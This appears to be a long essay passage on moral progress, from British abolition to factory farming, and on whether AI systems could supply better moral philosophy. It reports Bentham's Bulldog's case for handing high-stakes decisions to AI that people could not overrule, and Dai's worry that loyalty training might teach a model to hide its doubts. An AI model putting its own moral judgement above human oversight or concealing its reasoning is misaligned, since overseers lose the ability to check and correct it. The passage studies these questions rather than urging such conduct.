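Henry was not unusual. In *Moral Capital* (2006), the historian Christopher Leslie Brown asks how antislavery sentiment in Britain turned into action, and rejects both purely economic and purely humanitarian answers. In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, an interview with the magazine Asterisk, he says people seldom organise around what they think is right, and more often find ways to justify what makes them uncomfortable. Roman and medieval lawyers had already called slavery contrary to nature, and Europeans had talked about natural rights for centuries without applying them to enslaved Africans.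 So by the 1770s, a lack of moral insight was probably not the main obstacle to action against slavery.

New ideas still helped by taking away an excuse for slavery, though they newly convinced few people that it was wrong. Slave-owners had long claimed that their slaves were captives from just wars, whose lives the victors had spared. In the mid-eighteenth century, writers began to treat this claim as a convenient fiction, and Montesquieu's *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748) did much to undermine the legal case for slavery. Brown now gives these changes in thinking more weight than he did when he wrote his book.

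### How Britain came to abolish slavery

The Quakers, a Protestant group with no fixed creed and no clergy with the authority to silence dissenters, were the first community to turn against slavery. They had owned slaves since they arrived in the Americas, but from the 1680s some of them objected that slavery required violence, which their faith forbade, and produced great wealth, which Quakers distrusted. As Brown told Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, Quakers in the mid-eighteenth century feared that they had become less devout than their grandparents, and opposing slavery became a way to restore their identity. Eventually they expelled members who would not give up their slaves.

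Quakers responded to slavery differently in different places. In Pennsylvania and the colonies around it, where slaves typically made up 5 to 10% of the population, Quakers led the campaign against slavery. Barbados depended on slave-grown sugar, and its Quakers never became significant abolitionists. Quakers in England readily agreed that slaveholding was wrong, since hardly any of them owned slaves, but at first they refused to lobby Parliament about it. Barbados and the mainland colonies differed in other ways too, but the comparison suggests that the argument against slavery persuaded people mainly where they had little to lose by acting on it.

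The American Revolution turned opposition to slavery from a religious scruple into a political issue. American rebels claimed natural rights, and British writers called them hypocrites for owning slaves. The Americans replied that British ships had brought the slaves. Neither side meant to free anyone, but once people saw slavery as somebody's fault, they could prove their virtue by opposing it. This is a good historical example of Dai's idea of changing what earns people status. Thomas Clarkson, whom Brown considers the most important English campaigner, hoped the cause would make him famous. Many evangelicals turned against slavery partly because planters would not let them preach to slaves. Brown can think of only one abolitionist, the Quaker pamphleteer Anthony Benezet, who cared more about abolition than about any other purpose.

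Enslaved people also fought for themselves. In 1791 they rose up in Saint-Domingue, the richest slave colony in the Americas, and their victory created Haiti. At Christmas 1831 up to 60,000 of Jamaica's 300,000 slaves joined a rebellion led by Samuel Sharpe, a Baptist deacon. The rebels had been following the abolitionists' progress in London and had planned a peaceful general strike. Colonial forces suppressed the rebellion in eleven days and killed hundreds of people, but Parliament abolished slavery less than two years later. The threat of further revolts gave even people who did not care about the slaves a reason to want slavery to end.

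Economics does not seem to have caused the British movement to abolish slavery, which began when the slave trade was at its height. The historian Eric Williams argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that economic interest drove British abolition from beginning to end. But economic historians have since examined the figures, and many think British slavery would have thrived through the nineteenth century if Parliament had left it alone. Brown told Wiblin that he knows of no slaveholders in the Americas who gave up slavery because it had become unprofitable. Economics may still have weakened the opposition to abolition, since Barbados had declined and some Britons came to believe that free labour was more efficient.

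The owners' interests did shape the settlement. *The collection of slavery compensation, 1835-43* (Anson and Bennett, 2022) describes how the 1833 Act freed more than 800,000 people and promised their owners £20 million. That was about 40% of the government's annual spending, according to HM Treasury (2018), or about £25 for each person freed and less than £1 for each inhabitant of the United Kingdom. The freed people received none of it, and most had to keep working unpaid for their former owners until 1838.

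Britain's 1833 buyout of slave owners was close to what Ord calls moral trade, with taxes making everyone contribute. A Briton willing to give up only a pound to end slavery could do almost nothing alone, but the whole country could buy out the owners. The buyout therefore supports the case for cooperation. Yet campaigners had worked for nearly fifty years to reach that point, and they needed luck. The Reform Act of 1832 had widened the franchise for reasons unrelated to slavery, and the new Parliament contained fewer allies of the slave owners.

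### Rival explanations

Several writers have tried to explain moral progress in general, not just single cases like abolition. Peter Singer argues in *The Expanding Circle* (1981) that reasoning tends to widen moral concern. People who must justify their conduct to others have to give reasons that others can accept, and it is hard to explain why those reasons should apply only within their own group. Steven Pinker attributes the decline of violence partly to reason, along with trade and effective government. If they are right, teaching people to reason about ethics should eventually improve how they treat outsiders.

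Principles may tend to spread, as Singer thinks, but often because somebody who needs them insists on it. *Evolutionary Explanations and the Debunking of Moral Beliefs*, by the philosopher Nathan Cofnas (2020), gives an example. In 1780 an enslaved woman in Massachusetts called Bett heard someone read out the state's new constitution, which declared all men "born free and equal". She sued for her freedom and won, and later took the name Elizabeth Freeman. The men who wrote that sentence could also have concluded that it ruled out slavery, but she had a much stronger motive to do so.

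The philosopher Michael Huemer, whom Cofnas is answering, thinks societies are converging on liberal values because those values are true. These values are the moral equality of persons, respect for individual dignity, and opposition to gratuitous violence and coercion. Over the centuries, opinion has moved toward them on slavery, torture, war, democracy and votes for women. This shift was too fast for genetic change to explain, and Huemer thinks that separate cultural explanations would require a string of coincidences. In his account, a few people in each generation have slightly more accurate moral views than their contemporaries and persuade the rest. John Locke, for example, defended toleration for other religions but not for atheists, and later reformers extended it to atheists. On this view, protecting dissenters and giving them time to persuade others matters most.

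The coincidence is less striking if most countries were following a few powerful ones. Suppose fifty countries each had an even chance of moving in a liberal direction. The chance that all fifty would do so is about one in a quadrillion (0.5^50) if they moved independently, but one in two if forty-nine of them copied the other one. Brown thinks no country abolished slavery independently of Britain's example or force. Britain used diplomatic and military pressure to end other countries' slave trades.

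We also judge past values by our own, so values naturally seem to have improved over time. Forethought points out that a utilitarian who wants to maximize total happiness might consider the move to smaller families a great loss. If American women had kept having at least four children each, the United States would now have more than a billion people, most of them presumably glad to be alive. Hopster, in *Explaining historical moral convergence*, also disputes Huemer's inference and argues that the historical record fits anti-realism better.

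Cofnas explains the same trend without appealing to moral truth. Most people dislike being bullied and robbed, so when majorities gain power they demand rules that protect them. As life becomes safer, people become more sensitive to violence and more inclined to empathise. Cofnas asks why the American revolutionaries, if they had perceived a truth about equality, failed to apply it to their slaves, a failure that self-interest easily explains.

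Some of Cofnas's evidence supports the case for cooperation. Among the Yanomamö of the Amazon, war causes roughly 42% of male deaths, and one warrior told an anthropologist that his people were tired of fighting but could not trust the others to stop. They already knew that peace was better but needed somebody to enforce it. Similarly, the American murder rate has fallen by about half since the 1990s, and Cofnas credits better policing, since Americans already disapproved of murder.

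In *From Rational Self-Interest to Liberalism*, Arvan (2021) accepts most of this history but thinks it undermines only the kind of moral realism on which moral truths are independent of what anyone wants. If moral truths are truths about enlightened self-interest, Cofnas's history supports them, because oppressed people rebel and organise until their oppressors also gain from reform. But this may take too long to matter to a particular oppressor. A planter who died rich in 1780 lost nothing by owning slaves, unless he cared about them. Arvan counts sympathy among the ends a rational person may pursue, so he can condemn a planter who had some sympathy for his slaves, but he has much weaker grounds for condemning one who had none.

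Economic development may also have driven moral change. Forethought cites the World Values Survey, an international study of people's beliefs, which finds that as countries industrialise and then move into knowledge work, their people tend to become less traditional and to care more about self-expression than survival. If this explains moral progress, economic growth may improve values more than philosophy does. When Wiblin asked whether such a shift could explain abolition, Brown answered, "Not at all." He pointed out that the richest nations of eighteenth-century Europe were deeply committed to slavery, as Rome had been. His examples are strong evidence that wealth alone does not make a ruling class kinder, but weaker evidence about societies in which most people are secure and educated, because neither Rome nor eighteenth-century Britain was such a society.

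In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill draws on Brown's research to argue that abolition was not inevitable and that people's values depend heavily on historical accidents. Brown told Wiblin that an antislavery movement was very unlikely to arise, but that once one existed, laws against slavery or the slave trade became far more likely. In the Asterisk interview he is more cautious, and denies only that abolition was inevitable. These claims cannot be tested by experiment. If MacAskill is right, it matters a great deal who starts a movement and which values the most powerful countries hold at the time. It would also be reckless to assume that progress will continue by itself, or to let anyone fix today's values permanently.

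### Victims who cannot protest

Elizabeth Freeman went to court and Samuel Sharpe organised a strike. Moorhouse and MacAskill warn in the Forethought essay that much past progress depended on people like them, who could speak up for themselves, which animals, future people and perhaps digital minds cannot do.

When victims protest, they show other people that something is wrong and make the wrong harder to continue. A society with poor moral judgement and weak moral motives can still improve if its victims protest. When the victims are silent, somebody else has to notice the wrong and act without pressure from them. Past progress may make our judgement and motives look better than they are, because victims pointed out and fought against so many of the wrongs that were corrected.

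Self-advocacy was never sufficient, though. Enslaved people had resisted for thousands of years before anyone abolished slavery in general, and people who escape a wrong do not always oppose it. Brown told Wiblin about West African princes who traded slaves until other traders captured them and shipped them to the Americas. When the princes eventually got home, they immediately resumed trading slaves.

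Outsiders also act for victims who have no voice in politics. Hundreds of thousands of Britons signed petitions against the slave trade, and Cofnas notes that concern for animals has grown around the world. But the Britons who signed usually gave up nothing. British abolitionists also did not ask enslaved people what they wanted, according to Brown, and nearly all expected them to keep working once free.

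Advocates for hens cannot ask the birds how they feel, but they can look for broken bones and observe what the birds choose. If a digital mind always says it is content, we may learn little even from its behaviour, and we would need a theory of which systems can suffer. The less the victims can show us, the more we need philosophical competence to recognise the wrong. Stopping it would still take motivation, or an agreement that meant stopping required little sacrifice.

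### The growth of factory farming

There were no factory farms in 1900. By 2025, according to Forethought, they were slaughtering more than 70 billion land animals a year, or eight to nine for every person alive. If this is morally wrong, one of the largest wrongs in history developed in the same century in which votes for women and civil rights spread. That is hard to explain on Huemer's account, though he could reply that reformers have only recently started on the problem. It is much less surprising on Cofnas's account, because the victims have no power. Factory farming would also show that richer societies can do more harm even while their values are becoming more liberal.

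New farming methods made meat cheap, so people with the same feelings about chickens as their great-grandparents would now eat many more of them. Eating more meat therefore doesn't show that people care less about animals than earlier generations did. Persson and Savulescu make a similar point about weapons, which let people with unchanged motives do far more damage.

Brown thinks factory farming persists even though people understand it perfectly well. "We know exactly what we're doing," he told Wiblin. He said he eats a lot of meat although he considers it indefensible, perhaps because he likes the taste, because he is weak, or because everyone else does it. Henry made a similar confession about owning slaves.

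Surveys suggest that only a minority have the guilty conscience Brown describes. Most of the non-philosophers whom Schwitzgebel and Rust questioned, and most Riverside students who had not studied meat ethics, did not say that eating such meat was wrong. They may honestly disagree with him, or they may have avoided thinking about it. Two university samples cannot establish what the general public believes, but they make it hard to explain factory farming entirely by weakness of will.

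Ignorance, indifference and habit should respond to different remedies. People who don't know how the animals live should eat less meat once they find out. Indifferent people should change only when the alternative is as cheap and tasty as meat. People who eat meat from habit might change if a canteen put the meatless dish first on the menu, even if they learned nothing and saved no money. The Riverside students bought a little less meat after a class on the subject, so ignorance or inattention seems to explain some of their behaviour. Indifference or habit could explain the purchases that didn't change, but we can't tell from the study how much each contributed.

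The history of the Quakers suggests another approach to factory farming, which is to make it easier to give up. Most people in rich countries are in the position of the Quakers in Barbados, because the practice they would have to condemn is part of their daily lives. Cheap and convincing meat substitutes would put them in a position more like Pennsylvania's, where people could take the argument seriously without giving up much. Brown expects that people with better alternatives may one day look back and wonder what was wrong with us. Not wanting the meat may be the main reason they find it easy to see that factory farming was wrong.

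## Whether AI can supply the missing philosophical ability

AI might help invent cheap meat substitutes, and it might also notice wrongs like factory farming before people do and work out which computer programs can suffer. If AI systems will soon reason about ethics better than people, we have much less reason to spend decades improving human reasoning first. People would only have to check the AI's philosophy and act on it, or let the AI act for them.

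In *Philosophers Ought to Develop, Theorize About, and Use Philosophically Relevant AI*, Clay and Ontiveros argue that AI tools could change philosophy about as much as writing did, and will probably speed up its progress significantly. Such tools fit the reasoning-first view because human philosophers would still judge the results. Relying on AI for philosophy that people cannot do themselves is a much bigger step.

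### Capable and willing

Carlsmith thinks AI systems will have to do philosophy whether or not anyone plans it. He works at Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, but writes on this subject only for himself. People use philosophy to extend their concepts to unfamiliar cases, and AI systems will meet many such cases because they will know and do things that no person could. For example, if a machine could predict how you would react to every possible wording of a piece of news, our ordinary idea of honesty would not settle which wording it should choose.

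Carlsmith wants AIs to handle these cases with "human-like philosophy", meaning philosophy that humans would endorse on reflection. He calls it human-like rather than correct because there may be no correct way to extend some concepts. For example, our existing moral practices may not settle whether using pigs in medical experiments is acceptable, but we might still want an AI to think about pigs in our way rather than in some other consistent way.

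An AI would need to be both able and disposed to do this philosophy. Carlsmith expects AI to become able eventually, since an AI that is better than people at everything will be better at philosophy too. He worries more about disposition, because a superintelligent AI might know exactly what people would conclude after long reflection and not care. Patrick Henry, similarly, knew that slavery was wrong and kept his slaves.

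His most urgent example is manipulation. People agree that brainwashing is manipulative but disagree about emotional rhetoric, and an AI that can predict how its listeners will respond will constantly face harder cases. It cannot always ask them what they would consider manipulative. It may know that they will approve of its plan under one description and object to it under another, so choosing how to describe the plan already raises the question of what counts as manipulation.

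Carlsmith thinks most other philosophical mistakes would be less serious. People already get many ethical questions wrong without ruining the future, and they don't need subtle philosophy to see that an AI should not kill everyone or lie about its motives. He would therefore start by building AI systems that follow instructions and do not turn against people, then use them to work on the finer questions. He admits that this order does not work well for manipulation, because the systems helping with the research could already be manipulating the researchers.

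### Handing over the decisions

Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, goes much further. Bentham's Bulldog is the pen name of the blogger Matthew Adelstein, who argues for *handoff*, which means giving AI systems, rather than people, the authority to make most high-stakes decisions. He does not think today's systems are ready, and sets six conditions:

- *Alignment:* there is strong evidence that the systems are not secretly pursuing other goals.
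- *Philosophical aptitude:* they want to find moral truths, change their minds for good reasons, and sometimes reach views that no people hold.
- *No lock-in:* they are willing to keep revising their values.
- *Coherence:* their preferences stay stable unless they find a good reason to change them.
- *Intelligence:* they are vastly more intelligent than people before they take over most decisions.
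- *Testing:* they have done well with smaller decisions, such as running a company, and have spent a period advising people on larger ones.

He expects such systems to decide better than people for three reasons. Developers can train an AI specifically for compassion and honesty, while evolution gave people only a limited amount of either. A superintelligent AI would also understand difficult factual questions better, and it could act fast enough to keep up with very rapid technological change.

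The argument also depends on a low opinion of human motives. Bentham's Bulldog thinks most people care about particular causes that move them but have little interest in doing whatever is best. If an AI told them that the suffering of wild animals was an enormous problem, he expects most would not care much. He therefore thinks that a wise AI adviser is not enough, and that letting people overrule a wiser AI would be like letting a beginner veto Magnus Carlsen's chess moves.

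Handoff would thus replace weak human motives as well as poor human reasoning, so it also competes with the motivation-first view. But the chess comparison assumes that we can tell who is better at moral philosophy. We know that Carlsen is better than a beginner because he wins, whereas population ethics has no wins or losses to show who is better at it.

Bentham's Bulldog guesses that a future guided by a compromise among reasonable moral views would have less than a tenth of the value of the best future, and that a future nobody steers would have less than a tenth of that, or under 1% of the best. On those figures, a handoff with a 10% chance of producing the best future, and no value otherwise, would be worth more than ten times as much as a future nobody steers. But a failed handoff could be much worse than nothing. If it did harm equal to a fifth of the best future's value in the other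 90% of cases, the expected value would be 0.1 − (0.9 × 0.2), or −0.08. So even someone who accepts his guesses should refuse a handoff until the conditions make disaster very unlikely.

### How to train a philosopher

In *Can AI do philosophy?*, Bentham's Bulldog gives about a 60% chance that the world could in principle build AI systems that find the right answers to important moral questions. He thinks current models answer philosophical questions better than most undergraduates but somewhat worse than PhD students.

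Philosophy requires few physical experiments, so AI could make progress without waiting for lab work. He also finds hope in human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who had more children and didn't directly reward good philosophy, yet people became able to do some. Philosophical ability may therefore come with general intelligence. He accepts that this could fail, because an AI that reasons well from bad starting points may only make its errors more consistent. Schaefer and Savulescu's programme for training human judges has the same weakness.

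One of his proposals is an "escalating ladder", in which human philosophers would grade AI systems on the quality of their reasoning, whether or not they agreed with the conclusions. Developers would use the grades to train a better system, which would grade the next one, and so on. The plan assumes that people can recognise philosophy somewhat better than their own, as a student can see that Derek Parfit is an outstanding philosopher without being able to write like him.

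Small errors could add up, however. If each generation has a 95% chance of choosing a successor that is really better rather than just more impressive, the chance that twenty generations in a row do so is about 36% (0.95^20). Fin Moorhouse, whose view is covered in Forethought's podcast interview with Adelstein, is similarly sceptical that systems can evaluate their own successors as well as the plan requires.

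Bentham's Bulldog finds another plan more promising, and credits it to the researcher Carl Shulman. Developers would train several superintelligent systems to reason in different ways. One might give great weight to intuitions about particular cases, and another to simple general principles. The developers would then test the systems on questions with checkable answers, in fields such as mathematics, physics and forecasting, and trust the one that did best on ethics questions too.

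Shulman's plan would eliminate ways of reasoning that generally lead to error, which is valuable. But two systems could forecast equally well and still disagree about whether twenty trillion barely tolerable lives are better than ten billion excellent ones, and their forecasting records would not show which system to believe.

Bentham's Bulldog would also trust the systems most where they agree. Their agreement is weaker evidence if they make the same mistakes for the same reasons. Three systems that each have a 20% chance of getting a yes-or-no question wrong have a 0.8% chance (0.2^3) of all being wrong if their errors are independent. That chance could be as high as 20% if they learned the same mistake from the same human books.

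### Dai's doubts

Dai expects AI to advance unevenly. Developers can train a model to reason by having it attempt many problems and rewarding the successful attempts. This takes little labor when a computer can check a proof or run a program, but in philosophy people have to judge each attempt, slowly and perhaps wrongly. Errors in philosophy are also harder to notice. A model that calculates 2 + 2 as 5 will soon write programs that fail, while one with a false theory of population ethics could run for years, perhaps indefinitely, before anything visibly went wrong.

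In a November 2026 essay for Forethought, James Tillman gives a related reason to expect a gap. Some recent models keep improving when they use far more computing power on a problem than they ever did in training. Tillman thinks this probably works best where small steps forward are easy to recognise, as in mathematics. He expects it to spread to other fields as models learn to detect finer differences in quality.

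The philosopher Timothy Williamson holds that philosophy differs from the sciences no more than the sciences differ from one another. If he is right, the abilities that make an AI good at theoretical physics may also make it good at philosophy. Dai replies that we have a formal, though impractical, theory of ideal learning from evidence, but nothing comparable for philosophy. Even a modest difference in speed could matter. If AI produced a century of scientific progress every year but half a century of philosophical progress, philosophy would be a century behind science after two years.

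Dai also fears that AI will become persuasive faster than it becomes wise. Suppose a system produces 1,000 moral arguments, of which 100 are sound, and readers accept 90% of the sound ones and 10% of the others. They then accept 90 good arguments and 90 bad ones. If the system learns to make half of its bad arguments convincing, they accept 90 good arguments and 450 bad ones. The system need not intend to deceive anyone, because a developer who rewards whatever readers find convincing will reward some of the bad arguments too. The most successful argument in the charity experiments, after all, greatly understated the usual cost of saving a life. (How much people should worry about "superpersuasion" is also a topic of Forethought's interview with Dai.)

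In December 2025 Dai added the worry that making AI loyal to people may make it worse at philosophy. Nobody has settled what values are or whether there are moral truths, so a competent philosopher should be unsure. An AI that is unsure cannot be certain that it ought to serve human wishes, since there might be an objective morality that conflicts with them. Training that rewards firm loyalty could therefore discourage this doubt. The AI might come to insist that there are no moral truths, or admit uncertainty in general but never apply it to its own values. It might also keep its doubts and learn to hide them.

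Someone who replied to Dai suggested dividing the work among AI systems. One could do philosophical research without seeing itself as an agent with a stake in the answer, while others gave strategic advice or just followed instructions. This would help, though the people who combined the results would need good judgement of their own.

Doubt also does not have to lead to disobedience. A civil servant can suspect that a policy is wrong and still carry it out, because she thinks officials should not overrule elected governments whenever they feel sure of themselves. An AI could likewise reason that people should stay in charge because nobody can yet check its moral views. Anthropic's written principles for Claude, which Bentham's Bulldog quotes, leave the philosophical question open. In them, Anthropic hopes that Claude will be good according to a true universal ethics if there is one, and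 otherwise according to whatever consensus humanity's moral traditions would grow into, if they would reach one. So a company can at least aim for loyalty without requiring certainty. Training may not achieve this, and Dai's concern that it could teach a model to conceal its doubts remains serious.

### Knowing when to stop

More recently, Dai has suggested that *strategic competence* may matter even more than philosophical competence. By this Dai means skill at judging which problems are urgent, what other parties will do, and which steps cannot be undone. During rapid progress, an AI might have to decide within days whether to join an alliance, how to answer a threat, or whether to accept an upgrade that could change its values. It could not rely on predicting what its user would say after years of thought, because the user might be a poor philosopher too.

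In reply to Carlsmith, Dai asks what will happen if AI systems become better than people at most things while their philosophy remains poor or distorted. By then it may be too late for people to stop. Dai sees one narrow way out, in which the systems recognise that they are bad at philosophy and how dangerous that is, and advise people to slow down. They could do this without solving any deep problem about consciousness. Dai thinks AI will probably lack this skill by default too, but that it may be somewhat easier to teach than philosophy itself.

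Strategic skill is also more dangerous to spread, as Dai admits, because it helps people with bad aims at least as much as people with good ones. One commenter proposed building tools that help groups plan together, instead of AI agents that are good strategists. That should reduce the risk that an AI will outmanoeuvre its users, but a group with bad aims could still use the tools.

### Proofs and proposals

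AI is now extremely good at mathematics. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 98% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of difficult problems, and had already helped to solve some long-open problems. In 2026 AI systems have proved a number of results that mathematicians had wanted for years, and people can check some of the proofs by computer without having to trust the AI.

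AI does much worse on some tasks that have no such checker. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models could tell good proposals for AI safety experiments from bad ones. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Experienced researchers scored them, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test used 92 pairs of proposals that the researchers scored at least two points apart on a five-point scale and felt strongly confident about. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs. Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would have agreed on 77%.

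Random guessing would average 50%, and almost all the models scored within two standard deviations of that. Even the 60% is weak evidence of skill. Guessing would get at least 55 of 92 pairs right about 4% of the time, so if ten models guessed independently, the chance that at least one would do this well is about one in three. Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on 74 pairs whose two proposals answered different research questions. The human figure is also rough. Agreement was 83% on the 50 pairs for which a single outside researcher had scored both proposals.

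A commenter on a LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor Fable 5 had a fair chance, since the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and Fable 5 apparently did little reasoning and could not search the web. More time might raise both scores. But Baig and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance, even though they were among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

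These results are only indirect evidence about ethics. An experiment on AI safety will work or fail, so the researchers were partly making predictions, and good predictions depend on practical experience that a moral philosopher doesn't need. A model could be bad at guessing which experiment will succeed and good at finding the flaw in an argument about animals, or the reverse. The test also measures agreement with experts, who may share a fashionable mistake. Still, the results suggest that a model can be superb at mathematics and have poor judgement about research, which is the kind of unevenness Dai expects.

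### Tests of philosophical judgement

Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) provide a closer test in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*. They collected short arguments about ethics, consciousness, decision theory, politics and AI safety, along with 951 critiques, and rated how good each critique was. They think people who disagree about a conclusion can often still agree on how good a critique is. For instance, a utilitarian and an opponent can both see that the trolley problem raises a more central objection to utilitarianism than a puzzle about infinite populations does.

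One of the arguments tries to derive an "ought" from an "is". Its first premise is that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and its second is that all her beliefs are true. It concludes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline. A bad critique objects that the first premise already contains an "ought", when that premise only reports what she believes. A good critique points out that the second premise contains the "ought", since it implies that people ought to do whatever she thinks they ought to. The human raters gave the bad critique an overall score of almost 0 out of 1, while Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9.

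Cooper and colleagues tested whether each model ranked two critiques of the same argument in the same order as their main rater. A wrong order counted for more when the rater's scores for the two critiques were further apart. GPT-5, the best model they tested, had an average error of 0.080, a little under half the 0.173 from random guessing. Stronger models generally did better, which gives some support to the hope that philosophical ability comes with general ability.

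Extra reasoning time, however, hardly helped. It reduced the error of Claude Opus 4.1 from 0.090 to 0.086 and increased that of Claude Sonnet 4 from 0.098 to 0.112, and both changes could be noise. Cooper and colleagues guess that companies train this kind of reasoning mainly on mathematics and programming and that it does not carry over, which agrees with Dai's view. But all these models date from 2025 or earlier, and the newest ones may well do better. A model could also have scored well partly for the wrong reasons, since AI models wrote a disproportionate share of the weak critiques, and the long critiques that the researchers wrote were nearly always strong.

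*ArgBench* (2026) combines 46 existing tests of skill with arguments, including finding them in a text, reasoning about them and writing them. The models were worst at judging how good an argument is. Asking them to reason step by step worked best for this skill, so the finding that reasoning barely helps may not hold generally.

Knowledge of philosophy is easier to test than philosophical judgement. Judges who hold different theories of law can read the same statute and reach different verdicts. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (Zheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test of whether models understand these theories and can apply them to cases. A model could apply every theory perfectly and still be bad at deciding which one is right, and that ability matters more for handoff.

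### Recognising better philosophy than our own

If an AI became better at ethics than any person, it might tell us something surprising, for example that we should stop creating a certain kind of digital mind. We would then have to decide whether it had understood something we had missed or made a mistake.

Checking an answer is sometimes much easier than finding it. A reader can follow a proof that took someone else years to discover. But confirming that a chess move is the best one can require examining nearly everything that could follow, which is as hard as finding the move. Philosophy may often be like this, since nobody knows how many rounds of objection and reply are still to come. Longer arguments are also more likely to contain an error that readers miss. If each step of a 200-step argument has an independent 1% chance of containing such an error, the chance that readers miss none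 is only about 13% (0.99^200).

Readers may also reject good arguments because the conclusions sound strange. If Athenian philosophers had graded an AI in Aristotle's day, they might have marked it down for condemning all slavery, and its developers would have trained it to stop. In Forethought's interview, Adelstein and Moorhouse discuss how rejecting moral conclusions that seem weird could lock in something mediocre. But some strange conclusions are wrong, so graders can't just reward strangeness.

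There are partial remedies. Carlsmith suggests collecting first-rate examples of people applying a principle to a new case, using AI to help people judge work beyond their own level, and examining a model's internal workings to see how it reached its answer. He would also let AI systems reflect on their values in a secure setting and study what they conclude. Developers could test models on arguments whose flaws philosophers discovered only later, provided the training data did not describe those flaws. A model that reliably found such flaws would deserve some trust when it criticised an argument that people still accept.

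These methods are better at showing that a system is bad at philosophy than at proving that it is great at it. That may be enough if the system is an adviser, since people can examine its arguments one at a time and reject them. It is much less reassuring if the system will have the final say, especially over irreversible decisions.

### Whether people would listen

Bentham's Bulldog predicts that people would mostly ignore an AI whose moral advice was inconvenient. Studies of meat-eating and of how people avoid information give this some support, but they did not test advice from a system that people had good reason to think was wiser than they were. AI could also make its advice easier to follow, for example by helping to develop a cheap meat substitute.

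If the prediction is right, handoff is also harder to achieve, because people who will not listen to an adviser have little reason to put the adviser in charge. Bentham's Bulldog replies that people already let future generations take over, although those generations will disagree with them, and that a chief executive may hand a company to a more capable successor with somewhat different values. But people die whether or not they approve of their successors, and a company usually chooses a new chief executive who will serve its existing goals. The company comparison explains why a government might let AI manage its power stations, but it gives the government much less reason to let AI decide how many galaxies to use for digital minds.

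His suggestion of a deal between rivals is more promising. Suppose two groups each have a 50% chance of winning a struggle for power, and each is 80% sure that a wise AI would take its side. Both would rather let the AI decide, although at least one of them will be disappointed. They would have to make the deal binding before hearing the answer, since the loser would want to withdraw afterwards.

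Developers also have to let the AI state its moral conclusions. A company can train its model to avoid moral criticism if customers find it annoying, or if the criticism concerns the company's own treatment of digital minds. Its executives could then have a model that is excellent at moral philosophy and never ask it uncomfortable questions.

A legislature could counter this without giving AI any authority. It could require an independent AI adviser to publish its moral objections to each important bill, and the bill's supporters to answer them before the vote. Politicians who cared little about ethics might still want to avoid giving a foolish answer in public. This would work only if voters could recognise a foolish answer, but that takes less philosophical ability than writing the objections.

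## What the answer implies for the timing of advanced AI

People who want to slow AI down usually have a purpose in mind for the extra time, and that purpose depends on which human failing they think matters most.

On the reasoning-first view, people should delay advanced AI until they, or AI systems they have good reason to trust, can answer the philosophical questions it raises. That could take decades, and a full long reflection would take far longer. On the motivation-first view, a delay helps only if people become less selfish in the meantime, or get better at keeping malevolent people away from power. Persson and Savulescu's warning about dangerous knowledge is a reason for slower progress. But nobody has a proven way to make people much kinder, so their motives could easily be the same after a delay as before it.

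People who think we need both better reasoning and better motivation have reason to delay advanced AI for each, but would gain little from a delay spent on only one. Those who put cooperation first need time to build specific institutions, such as inspections and courts, before anyone is strong enough to ignore them, which might take years rather than decades. People who expect AI to become good at philosophy soon can accept the shortest delay, just long enough to check that it has.

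### Two plans

Dai would pause AI development now, for several decades if necessary. During the pause, people would work on metaphilosophy and find ways to enhance human intelligence, so that cleverer people could take over the work. Dai thinks that without a pause of this length, at least one of the major problems AI raises will probably remain unsolved, even if AI never tries to seize power.

MacAskill wants a later and shorter delay. He would slow down the *intelligence explosion*, a period in which AI systems do AI research and so improve AI faster and faster. In particular, he would pause when AI reaches about human level, and people would then use the AI systems to work on the remaining problems. He would prepare by training AI for this work early, so that it could start months sooner, and by getting leaders to listen to the results. He also favours precautions that take few resources,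 such as checking models for hidden backdoors and agreeing that AI systems must obey the law.

The two pauses might start only about two years apart. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a July 2026 interview, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo gives the end of 2028 as his median estimate for the full automation of AI research. The two-year gap assumes that he is right and that this is roughly what MacAskill means by human level. The larger disagreement is over how long the pause should last and who should do the thinking.

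Another participant in their exchange suggested three views that could lead someone to prefer MacAskill's plan. The first is that a pause of decades would be best but is politically impossible, so improving AI's philosophy is the best option left. The second is that people can reach a nearly ideal future by sharing out the universe and trading, without solving the deep problems first. The third is that AI systems as good as the best human philosophers would make better decisions than the politicians who would otherwise make them. An election could lead someone to give up the first view, but they would need a philosophical argument to give up the second and evidence about AI to give up the third.

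The same participant asked Dai what to do with a billion dollars' worth of AI labour if there were no pause. Dai suggested first asking a strategically competent AI what questions to ask it, but admitted that leaders might not think to do this or might not trust the answers.

### What another decade is worth

MacAskill argues that the first months of delay are worth the most. If the value of a slowdown grows with the logarithm of its length, so that each doubling adds the same amount, then stretching the intelligence explosion from six months to a year gains as much as stretching it from ten years to twenty. The longer extension takes twenty times as much extra time and is much harder to achieve.

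He thinks returns probably diminish even faster than this. Researchers usually solve the easier problems first, and once a problem is completely solved, more time adds nothing. A short delay also keeps people from being taken by surprise.

Dai replies that a good future may depend on solving several problems, and that failing at any one of them could lose most of the value. Let the chance of solving one problem after a pause of *x* years be

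*f*(*x*) = 1 − 1/2^(1 + *x*/10)

The chance of failing to solve a problem is 50% with no pause and halves with every ten years of pause. If four such problems are independent, the chance of solving all of them is *f*(*x*)^4, where *f*(*x*) is the chance of solving one after a pause of *x* years.

| Length of pause | One problem | Four independent problems |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.06 |
| 10 years | 0.75 | 0.32 |
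| 20 years | 0.875 | 0.59 |
| 30 years | 0.94 | 0.77 |

The second decade adds half as much as the first to the chance of solving one problem (0.125 against 0.25). It adds slightly more than the first to the chance of solving all four (0.27 against 0.25), because progress on one problem helps little until the others are nearly solved too. The third decade adds less than the second. With *n* problems on this curve, returns rise until each problem's chance of failure has fallen to 1/*n*. That takes ten years for four problems and twenty for eight. With two problems, returns diminish from the start.

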